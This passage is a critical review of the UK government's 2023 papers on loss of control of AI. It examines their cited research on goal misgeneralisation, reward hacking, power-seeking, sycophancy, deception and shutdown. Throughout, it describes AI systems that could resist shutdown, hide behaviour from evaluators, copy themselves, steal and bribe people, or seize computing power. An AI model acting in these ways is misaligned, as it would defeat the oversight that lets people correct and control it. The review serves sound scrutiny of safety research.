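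To prove that a model behaves as people expect, someone would therefore have to define mathematically which differences between inputs ought to matter. A rough definition is possible for pixels. It is much harder for requests to a chatbot, since a single word can turn an innocent question into a dangerous one, while a complete rewording may make no relevant difference. This is the specification problem again, which DSIT comes close to acknowledging when it writes that verification would require better ways to specify what people consider relevant. As of 2026, nobody had produced such a proof for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

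## The 2023 discussion paper on loss of control

The last risk covered in the UK government's discussion paper is that people could lose control of AI systems. The government's summaries of the Bletchley summit show that this subject had its own roundtable there. The sources cited for this risk, in notes 248 to 279, are more varied than those for building and testing safe models. They include laboratory experiments, newspaper articles, a philosopher's book and a consultancy's survey.

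DSIT describes two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions until it became too difficult to take them back, or AI systems might act to increase their own influence. The second would require a system to have both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The two could reinforce each other, since a system that already manages a country's electricity and payments would have less control left to gain.

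### Handing over decisions

DSIT claims that organisations around the world are "already deploying misaligned AI systems" that cause harm in unexpected ways. Its source, in note 250, is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which DSIT credits to Kumar and colleagues. The paper argues that many AI systems do not work. This is different from misalignment, because a diagnostic tool that can't diagnose isn't pursuing some other goal instead.

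DSIT's glossary defines alignment in terms of behaviour as well as goals. By that definition, any system that malfunctions is misaligned, and the claim would be true. But it would do little to support an argument about loss of control, because people can often see that a tool doesn't work and stop using it. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal may perform well enough that nobody wants to stop using it. DSIT also writes that people keep handing over control because AI is often at least as effective as human decision-making, or because it is cheaper. If *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is right, many of these systems may not be effective, though they could still be cheaper.

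DSIT's three examples have the same difficulty. DSIT cites research by Whittaker and colleagues for the claim that recommendation algorithms increase the consumption of extremist content. This example is the closest to misalignment, because a system rewarded for holding people's attention may do so in ways that nobody chose. If the company wanted only attention, though, the system is doing what its operator intended and is misaligned only with everyone else's interests. The other two examples are medical. For misdiagnosis, DSIT cites an article about IBM's Watson with the words "overpromised and underdelivered" in its title, which again suggests a product that worked badly.

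The evidence that people trust AI too much is more direct. In a Deloitte survey, 43 per cent of people who had used generative AI wrongly believed it always produces factually correct answers, and 38 per cent believed it is unbiased. DSIT refers to "surveys" but cites only this one. It also cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. This evidence helps to explain why people would hand over decisions, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to take them back. DSIT gives no source for its statement that the cost of restoring human control will rise as the economy comes to depend on AI.

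DSIT relies mainly on a scenario for that part of the argument. Note 262 cites *What Failure Looks Like*, which describes how AI systems might steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Paul Christiano, who reviewed the discussion paper, wrote the piece, although the note does not name him. DSIT fairly presents it as an account of what the process "might look like". A scenario can make a possibility easier to understand, but it is not evidence that the possibility is likely, and a reviewer's authorship doesn't change that.

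### Learning the wrong goal

A system could become disposed to reduce human control because someone instructs it to. DSIT gives the example of a bad actor who tells a system to preserve itself, and cites Yoshua Bengio, another of the reviewers. Aligning the system with its operator would not prevent this, since an obedient system would carry out the instruction. The other possibility is that the system has unintended goals, and DSIT cites the most alignment research on this point. Note 268 lists five sources for the statement that researchers have observed many examples of unintended goal-directed behaviour in the laboratory.

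Two of the five are about goal misgeneralisation, the failure of the robot that kept carrying rubbish to the door. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points, ten of them, only for reaching a coin. The software generates new levels automatically, so the agent has to learn to play rather than memorise a route.

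During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which one the researchers meant, and it apparently learned whichever was easier.

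The agent's failure was more complete than its score suggests. In a later study, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent because the coin is often in the agent's path. The researchers thought the 3.63-point difference might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

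The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through each of the 114 times it reached the wall.

They also proposed a formal way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. Call the agent's path through the level τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of seeing that path from a system that is pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have, and p_dev(τ) the probability of seeing it from a system that just follows some fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

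p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The researchers tried this on a small grid where they could calculate both numbers. One agent walked to the place where its target used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another agent got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger settings, as the researchers acknowledged, so it is not a practical test for a language model.

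DSIT does not mention that a small change to the training greatly reduced the problem. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. When Stuart Armstrong told journalists about his company's progress on CoinRun, he was referring to another attempted remedy, a method called ACE. *CoinRun* describes an ACE agent that kept learning on the new levels without any information about rewards and would turn back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

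Varying the coin's position is easy once somebody has noticed that it matters, but it is hard to know what to vary. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagined an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a woman who liked to meet her friends there. When she asks for a video call instead during the pandemic, it tries to persuade her to go out. To train it for this situation, its developers would have had to think of a pandemic beforehand.

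Shah and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, also gave five examples from real systems. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the guide and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see that it was losing points. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is also a failure to generalise but a much less harmful one.

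Another example is more relevant to loss of control, because the agent's own success changed its circumstances. The agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was still clumsy, chopping as fast as possible was a good policy. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where the trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it could not recover.

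Only two of the five examples involved language models. The researchers showed DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten worked sums, each with two unknown letters, in which the computer prompted the user for the missing values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before answering. The other model was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues called this only a possible example, because OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first. The raters may have rewarded such answers, in which case the model was behaving as trained.

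Shah and colleagues also acknowledged that they had designed many of the examples to show the failure, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. In its sentence, DSIT claims only that there are many examples, which is accurate.

### When the reward is wrong

The other three sources in note 268 concern rewards that do not match what the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. The score is the easiest way to tell this failure from the one in CoinRun. The Lego robot scored highly for doing the wrong thing, whereas the CoinRun agent missed many of its points.

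DSIT's five sources are not fully independent. One is a collection that includes the robot claw from note 105, and another is OpenAI's account of the same claw. The collection leaves out cases where designers succeeded, so it can't show how often they go wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues described amusing cases and also explained why the problem might get worse. A better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Outside a simulation, a system might also be able to change whatever measures its success. In their hypothetical example, a traffic system rewarded for satisfying drivers could either give good directions or nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging them would be a small loss of human control that the drivers might not notice.

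Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether flawed rewards lead to worse results when agents are more capable. They built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true reward, which measured what the designers wanted. In some cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

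DSIT cites this study as one more example, but it is more relevant to future systems than the others are. A list of past failures leaves open the possibility that better systems will make fewer of them, but Pan and colleagues found cases where better systems made more. Because the changes can be sudden, evaluators might also find nothing wrong with one model and wrongly expect the same of the next. The evidence comes from only four environments, in which the researchers had introduced the flaws on purpose.

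### From the laboratory to power-seeking

None of these agents tried to take control of anything. DSIT adds two claims to connect their behaviour to loss of control. The first is that reducing human control would advance many possible unintended goals, for which it cites chapter 7 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The reasoning is that a system can't achieve its goal after someone has switched it off, and that money and computing power are useful for almost anything. A system could therefore have a reason to resist people without valuing power for its own sake.

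DSIT's second claim is that future systems may consistently do what advances their goals, and so might reduce human control without anyone telling them to. It cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022). Ngo and colleagues considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could surpass people at many critical tasks. They argued that if developers trained it the way they trained the best models of the time, it could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to achieve them. It might also appear aligned when it was not. They reviewed emerging evidence for each of these properties, but concluded only that this could happen without a substantial effort to prevent it, so DSIT's "may" and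 "might" represent their view fairly.

This conclusion follows from the experiments only under several assumptions that DSIT doesn't state. One is that the unintended goal is open-ended. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of a level achieves it within seconds and has no use for more power. The system must also have enough information about its situation to predict that people could stop it, and the CoinRun agent's environment contained no people and no off switch. Finally, developers would have to miss the problem or be unable to remove it through training.

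The most important assumption is that the system plans. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues used, a model has a goal if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally. A habit of moving right would qualify, but it would not lead an agent to disable its off switch. To do that, the agent would have to work out that the switch could prevent it from achieving its goal. The experiments show that a system can behave as though it has the wrong goal, whereas Bostrom's argument applies to a system that reasons about how to achieve its goal.

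Shah and colleagues told a story about a future AI programmer. People approve its work by clicking a button marked "merge", and it learns to pursue the clicks instead of good code. It learns from the internet that it is a neural network and that researchers would shut it down if it behaved catastrophically. It waits until it can act unnoticed, then copies itself to other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues called the story speculative and "quite implausible" as written, but they knew of no technical reason why something like it could not happen.

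There may be a shorter route to power-seeking that needs less planning. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect them eagerly. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. The agent had acquired a habit of collecting keys because this had helped it earn points in training, not because it had reasoned that they might be useful. If training can do the same with money or computing power, a system could end up seeking more of them than its task requires. That is still far from resisting its operators, but this experiment comes closer to power-seeking than any of the others, and DSIT does not single it out.

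Researchers in 2026 still faced a gap between the examples and the feared outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the many known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards as typically unintended but benign. This doesn't refute the argument about power-seeking, which concerns more capable systems, but it means that the number of examples can't settle how dangerous such a system would be.

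### Early signs of capability

A system disposed to reduce human control would pose this risk only if it were also capable of doing so. DSIT wrote that the systems of 2023 had some basic abilities that could be relevant, but not enough to pose significant risks, and that some people doubted that AI would ever develop more. Most of its evidence is about manipulation.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, appears in three notes. DSIT credits it to Perez in one and to Schiefer in the other two. According to DSIT, the research found that language models tend to respond as though they shared the user's stated views, and that larger models do this more than smaller ones. DSIT uses the finding in note 162 to explain how a model might encourage radical opinions, and in note 257 to help explain why people rely on AI too much,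 since they like to have their beliefs confirmed. In note 276, DSIT cites it as an early sign of an ability to manipulate.

The third use is the weakest, because a model that agrees with everybody isn't steering people toward a particular view. Flattery can still help a manipulator, though, and DSIT says only that predicting people's views "could be useful" for manipulation. The finding is more interesting as evidence about a model's disposition. Few developers would want a model that changes its answer to suit the listener, so this is a plausible case of unintended behaviour in a large language model. The sources in note 268 contain few such cases, and DSIT could have used the finding there to show that the problem was not confined to video games and simulated robots.

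DSIT cites *Hoodwinked*, by Aidan O'Gara, for the findings that frontier models can keep up coherent lies in simple deception games and that larger models lie more persuasively. Lying is part of the task in these games, so doing it well shows an ability but doesn't show whether a model would lie to its developers when they wanted the truth. The citation is sound because DSIT was discussing ability at this point.

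In a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 participants wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion. In a survey afterwards, they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. This is better evidence of influence than flattery is, because the participants' views moved towards the model's. It is also evidence about any slanted writing assistant, including one whose owner chose the slant. The result can be explained without assuming that the model intended to persuade anyone.

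DSIT also cites a study of people's relationships with a companion chatbot based on GPT-3, and quotes a user who was "happily retired from human relationships". The quote shows how attached a person can become, but not how common such attachment is.

The paper's last note, 279, cites a study by Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, an organisation that tested frontier models. They examined whether AI agents could do things that would help them to survive and copy themselves on the internet. In the main text, DSIT states that no system could yet replicate on its own, but that agents could perform "some relevant tasks". Note 279 doesn't show how limited the agents were, but DSIT describes their failures in note 63. The researchers tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's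 recent recruits. DSIT's statement was accurate in 2023, but AISI's later measurements of autonomy soon superseded it.

### Well-known work that is missing

None of DSIT's 279 notes cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They considered the possibility that a trained model might itself search for the best way to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. They called this mesa-optimisation. DSIT's argument needs this assumption about planning, but the experiments do not demonstrate it. Langosco and colleagues discussed the work and stated that their own experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues also discussed it. A delegate who followed up note 268 would therefore have found the idea, but DSIT's text does not tell readers that the argument needs a further assumption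 to get from the agent with the coin to the system that seeks power.

AI safety via debate is also missing from the notes. It proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a judge, with each rewarded for credibly exposing flaws in the other's work. The aim is to help people supervise work too difficult for them to check alone. Note 55 does cite a paper on "multiagent debate", but DSIT uses it to show that AI systems working together can perform better.

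The discussion paper cites two other works on supervising AI only as evidence about capabilities. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues, appears in the notes because self-criticism could help an agent correct its own mistakes. The notes also cite OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a programme to align systems much more intelligent than people, because it shows that a leading company thought it might build such systems within the decade.

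As a result, these pages cite research on how control might be lost but almost none on how to keep it. The paper called for more research, so delegates could reasonably have wanted to know what kind of research was needed.

### How the paper cites disagreement

DSIT says seven times in these pages that experts dispute the risk or doubt that the necessary systems will ever exist. The only source it cites for these statements is the article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who criticise the claims made for AI. Note 248 cites it for the statement that many experts think loss of control very unlikely and that some think the subject distracts from present harms. Note 271 cites it again, under Bender's name alone, for the view that nobody can judge how plausible such scenarios are.

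The article's title matches the complaint about distraction, but one opinion article by two people is poor support for a claim about what "many experts" think. DSIT had better evidence in a survey of natural language processing researchers, which it had already cited in note 102 for the claim that many of them were not concerned about AI that matches human performance.

The paper introduces the worried experts more fully. Note 249 names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and describes them as the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time. It also quotes the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement, as did more than 100 professors of AI. Their signatures are good evidence that serious people were alarmed, but weaker evidence for DSIT's claim that they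 were alarmed about losing control, because the quoted sentence does not say how AI might cause extinction. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it.

DSIT could have cited sceptics with more technical objections. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who disputed the claim about sudden abilities, also told the Science Media Centre that language models had not developed unplanned reasoning abilities and so gave no grounds for fearing an existential threat. This was an objection to the claim about capability, though its premise has become much harder to defend as models have improved. In the same set of reactions, Armstrong said the government had made the "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. DSIT's wording was more cautious. It attributed the fear of a permanent catastrophe to "many experts" and said in the same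 paragraph that others disagreed.

DSIT ends its discussion by noting that a catastrophe would require AI systems to have some control over, for example, military or financial systems, and that this "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Both adjectives were fair in 2023, but the notes give little idea of what the dispute is about. People can doubt that highly capable agents will exist, or accept that they will and doubt that they would seek power. None of the sceptical sources addresses the second question. Bender and Hanna's objection is about where attention and money should go. DSIT concludes that the risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". For anyone who thinks the subject is a distraction, that conclusion amounts to taking the other side, even though it sounds neutral.

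## The Government Office for Science paper on future risks

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote Annex A, a companion to DSIT's discussion paper published the same day. Annex A looks ahead to 2030 and has 189 notes, but its discussion of alignment relies less on published research than on what people told GO-Science staff.

### Experts as a source

The annex ends with a list of the people who advised GO-Science, attended its workshops or commented on drafts. Seven worked for Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The list also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Several academics on the list study technology's place in society, such as the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

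The text identifies these people only as "experts", "some experts" or "most experts we spoke to". GO-Science warns that many of those who expect human-level AI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment is highly likely to influence what industry figures say. Readers can't apply this warning to the rest of the annex because they can't tell whether an opinion about, for example, shutting down AI systems came from a DeepMind executive or a professor of robotics.

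The list includes Maria Liakata, who told the Science Media Centre that the government's papers synthesised the literature well. Her place on it affects how her praise should be read.

The experts GO-Science interviewed gave estimates for the arrival of AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science explains in a note that these experts were not a representative sample, but it includes no such note where it reports what "many experts" think about existential risk.

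### Safety as a socio-technical problem

GO-Science calls AI safety a "socio-technical challenge", meaning that harm depends on people and institutions as well as the technology. For example, a hospital could buy a well-aligned diagnostic model and still harm patients because its doctors have no time to check the results. Technical work alone therefore can't make AI safe, and alignment research is one part of a field that also includes responsible and trustworthy AI.

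GO-Science lists several technical difficulties. Large neural networks are hard to interpret and predict, and developers' tools for evaluating them are mostly neither standardised nor open to outside review. As systems become more general, it will be harder to test them for every use before release. Safety work also has to keep pace with changes in the models. GO-Science mostly cites surveys for these points. It cites one on medical imaging for the claim that poor interpretability has probably slowed the adoption of AI in some sectors.

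GO-Science writes that AI systems should operate in line with human values and with legal principles such as fair process and proportionality. It cites a 2018 article by Marion Oswald, a legal scholar it also consulted, on how English administrative law could apply to public bodies that use algorithms. Alignment researchers seldom cite this kind of work. But judges have long had to decide what it means for an official to use discretion properly, and their rulings are at least a start on specifying what an AI system should do in a benefits office.

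GO-Science then cites *Constitutional AI* as evidence that companies are already building values into their models, and adds that who decides these values is a key question for the future. GO-Science treats this choice as part of building the system, which is more realistic than DSIT's suggestion that it comes afterwards.

### The verdict on existential risk

GO-Science defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned or inadequately controlled. It adds that many experts consider the likelihood very low and see few plausible routes to such an outcome.

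The first half of this verdict is weak because it would be true even if the risk were tiny. Nobody can rule out much about systems that don't exist yet. Ministers would want to know how likely the threat is, but GO-Science offers only the opinion of "many experts", without a note identifying them.

The executive summary makes that opinion harder to interpret, because it describes the experts as thinking the threat "highly unlikely". On the scale that government intelligence analysts use for such phrases, which the annex reproduces, "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 20 per cent, and "remote chance" means anything up to 5 per cent. The sceptics can hardly have meant that the chance of extinction or collapse was at least one in ten. GO-Science was reporting other people's views and probably used the phrase in its everyday sense, but an official who knew the scale could read it as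 10 to 20 per cent.

GO-Science describes three pathways to catastrophe. The first is misalignment, where a self-improving system harms people in pursuing the goals it was given and can avoid being corrected or switched off. In the second, one company gets so far ahead that many key systems depend on its model, which then fails in unexpected ways. In the third, people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they can't manage without technology they don't understand. The third pathway closely resembles DSIT's account of handing over decisions.

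The main source for the pathways is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, which also published the statement on extinction. They sort the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI that people can't control. The last category includes systems that exploit flawed measures of success, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive people. One of their examples of an organisational accident is also an alignment failure. While tidying code, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and the model they were training overnight learned to produce the worst text it could. GO-Science doesn't use this example, though it would have illustrated its point about socio-technical problems well.

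GO-Science also doesn't treat malicious use as a separate pathway. It mentions misuse only as a possible cause of failure in a dominant company's systems, although the executive summary lists it beside misalignment as a way that AI could become an existential threat. A second source, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, argues that existing kinds of AI could make other catastrophes more likely without any misaligned superintelligence. The third is a forum post. None of the three sources describes an experiment, and GO-Science cites none of the laboratory examples of unintended goals that DSIT listed. The annex therefore warns that misalignment might be catastrophic without mentioning that researchers had observed it on a small scale.

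### Warning signs and remedies

The people GO-Science consulted named five capabilities that could increase the risk: autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, cooperation with other capable AI systems, situational awareness, and self-improvement. Testers could miss a model's harmful characteristics if it has situational awareness, which here means the ability to tell training from deployment. DSIT's passage on evaluation does not mention this problem.

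Earlier in the annex, where it discusses future capabilities, GO-Science cites *Taken out of context* (2023) as a source for situational awareness. In the paper, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' answers. When they later told a model that it was this chatbot, it could answer in German. Larger models did better, although the method worked only if the training documents described the chatbot in many different ways. The experiment shows that a model can act on facts about itself that it has only read. A model would need this ability to recognise a test from documents about testing, but the experiment doesn't show that any model had recognised a test this way.

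GO-Science suggests five kinds of technical measure:

- making models' decisions more transparent
- aligning models with human values and intent, with metrics to monitor the result
- limiting the tools that a model can use
- "tripwires" that detect misalignment and shut the system down
- measures to stop a model evading its limits, or systems that let people shut it down

The paper says the necessary methods are not well developed and that experts disagree about whether they are feasible. It also suggests that governments could require developers to report large training runs and assess their models' alignment. It acknowledges that alignment is difficult to quantify, but doesn't explain what these assessments would measure.

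### What counts as misaligned

In note iii, GO-Science defines a misaligned system as one that "has the capability to pursue an objective in unintended ways" that conflict with "limitations embedded during development" and, more broadly, with society's "moral or ethical norms".

GO-Science's definition concerns what a system is capable of doing, while DSIT's glossary defines alignment in terms of a system's goals and behaviours. Under GO-Science's definition, a powerful system that always behaved well could count as misaligned. GO-Science can't have meant this, since it would make almost any sufficiently capable system misaligned.

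GO-Science also describes a system that pursues its objective in the wrong way, whereas DSIT's definition includes a system with the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a standard example of misalignment, but it fits note iii badly because it was pursuing a different goal and broke no limitation built into it. The note better describes the robot that turned a Lego block upside down to score points.

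The third difference is an improvement because note iii clarifies a case that DSIT's definition left unclear. Under note iii, misaligned behaviour has to be unintended, so a system that obeys a developer with terrible aims is not misaligned, however much harm it does. GO-Science would presumably call that misuse.

### Two papers on switching machines off

The annex has notes for only the last of the five technical measures. GO-Science meant to cite two works from 2016, which give mathematical answers to different questions about shutdown.

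*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, is about when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, the machine is considering an action but is uncertain how good it would be for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine believes that the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Its three options then have these expected values:

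- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person judges correctly, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one.

The machine does best by waiting, even though it cares only about the value of the outcome and has no rule telling it to obey. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action and E means the expected value, the gain from waiting is

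E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is never negative when the person judges correctly, because such a person only prevents bad outcomes. But it shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The table shows the gain over acting or switching off, whichever is better. The last column shows how often the person could err before the gain disappeared, if they were equally likely to block a good action and to allow a bad one.

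| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine that is certain about what people want has nothing to learn from a person's decision about whether to switch it off. If it thinks there is any chance that the person will wrongly switch it off, it does better to act without waiting for that decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommended building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat a person's decision as evidence about it. The result is less reassuring about a machine that is certain but mistaken, which is the kind people would most need to switch off.

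*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, is about machines that learn from experience while an operator occasionally interrupts them. The danger is that the interruptions will affect what the machine learns. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors, which is not what its operators intended. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

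Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. For the value of what follows, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, whatever the robot does, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, even if an operator forced it.

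If someone intervenes half the time, and fetching boxes is worth 10 without an intervention and nothing with one, Sarsa learns a value of about 5 for fetching. The robot therefore stays inside if sorting is worth 7. Q-learning still learns a value of 10, so the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without changes, as long as the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa needs a simple modification to be safely interruptible. They also showed that an ideal learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, could be made interruptible in deterministic environments. Their proofs don't cover the usual methods of training frontier models. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT with an algorithm that learns from the model's own actions, as Sarsa does.

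One line in GO-Science's list refers to work on shutdown, and a reader could assume from it that this work had produced something that works. Its wording about stopping a model from evading its limits is fairly close to the aim of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, but it omits that the result depends on the algorithm. It also omits the main idea of *The Off-Switch Game*, that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer.

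Both citations would have fit better in the next paragraph of the annex, where GO-Science explains that experts disagree about reliable shutdown partly because they don't know whether models would develop a goal of avoiding it. Both papers address that question for simplified machines.

### Notes that lead to the wrong works

The two notes on shutdown, 118 and 119, lead to only one of these papers. Entry 118 in the reference list is *The Off-Switch Game*, but entry 119 is a paper on using GPT-4 to correct machine translations. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is entry 117.

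This is because each note number in the text from 80 to 119 is one higher than it should be. For instance, note 80 is attached to a statement about demand for AI skills, but the article on that subject is entry 79. The numbers match again only because GO-Science used 119 twice, first for shutdown and then, correctly, for translation.

The slip does the most damage in the passage on existential risk, where a reader relying on the note numbers would place some sources on the wrong side of the debate. GO-Science attached notes 110 to 113 to the calls for governments to treat existential risk as a global priority. That range leaves out the extinction statement, which is entry 109, and its last entry is Bender and Hanna's article, which opposes making existential risk a priority. Note 114 is attached to the sceptics' worry that the subject distracts from more immediate harms, but the entry with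 that number is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

The PDF copy of the UK government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) hosted by the National Technical University of Athens has the same mistake, so the conversion to a web page probably didn't cause it. That copy also contains "Error! Bookmark not defined." in two places, the message Microsoft Word prints when a cross-reference breaks. Most likely somebody deleted a reference late in the drafting and didn't update the numbers after it.

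One other mismatch is unrelated to the slip. GO-Science cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, for the claim that models perform better when their training data contains more relevant information, but the study is about whether models explain their reasoning accurately. Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions and justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. GO-Science doesn't mention this finding, which is important for alignment because it suggests that people can't simply trust a model's account of its reasoning.

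### Forum posts among the references

GO-Science warned that many of its references were preprints, but didn't mention that four were posts on web forums where alignment researchers and enthusiasts discuss their work. Three come from the Alignment Forum and are about forecasting how capable AI will become. The fourth, *Paths to failure*, comes from LessWrong, a related forum with a wider membership, and is the third source for the pathways to catastrophe.

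Much alignment research first appears on these forums, so GO-Science could hardly have covered the field without them. A good post can attract closer criticism than a preprint. But posts can be published without a reviewer's approval, and GO-Science lists *Paths to failure* beside the two papers as though they had the same standing. The link in the PDF goes to the comments below the post, where a reader would find any objections.

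### Alignment in the 2030 scenarios

GO-Science included short versions of five scenarios for 2030 in Annex A and promised the full versions "shortly". The government added them to the paper's web page as Annex C in April 2025, 18 months later. In GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), safety is one of five uncertainties that distinguish the scenarios, and it includes how well a system's behaviour "aligns to societal values". GO-Science scored each scenario's safety from 1 (least safe) to 5.

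| Scenario | Safety score | Alignment material in the Annex A version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 1 | Agents set their own sub-goals and hijack computing power to complete tasks |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 5 | Systems do what their operators expect but harm other people |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | None, since the harm comes mainly from criminals and hostile states |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 4 | Evaluators fear that a system is hiding things because it recognises a test |
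| AI disappoints | 4 | Slow progress gives safety researchers time to make breakthroughs |

The first scenario contains the clearest case of misalignment, in which agents, to help them finish a task, take resources they were never given. GO-Science attributes some of the resulting harm to accidents and the rest to people who use the agents maliciously. It gives the workforce scenario its top rating for safety, although the systems in that scenario cause unemployment and poverty. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, those systems are directly aligned but socially misaligned. GO-Science consulted Korinek but didn't use this distinction.

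The "knife edge" scenario has the strangest score. It scores as highly as the scenario in which AI disappoints, even though evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception and some researchers fear that the system could improve itself into an uncontrollable superintelligence. GO-Science may have been scoring the safety measures that companies developed before this system arrived, in which case the score is a poor guide to the danger.

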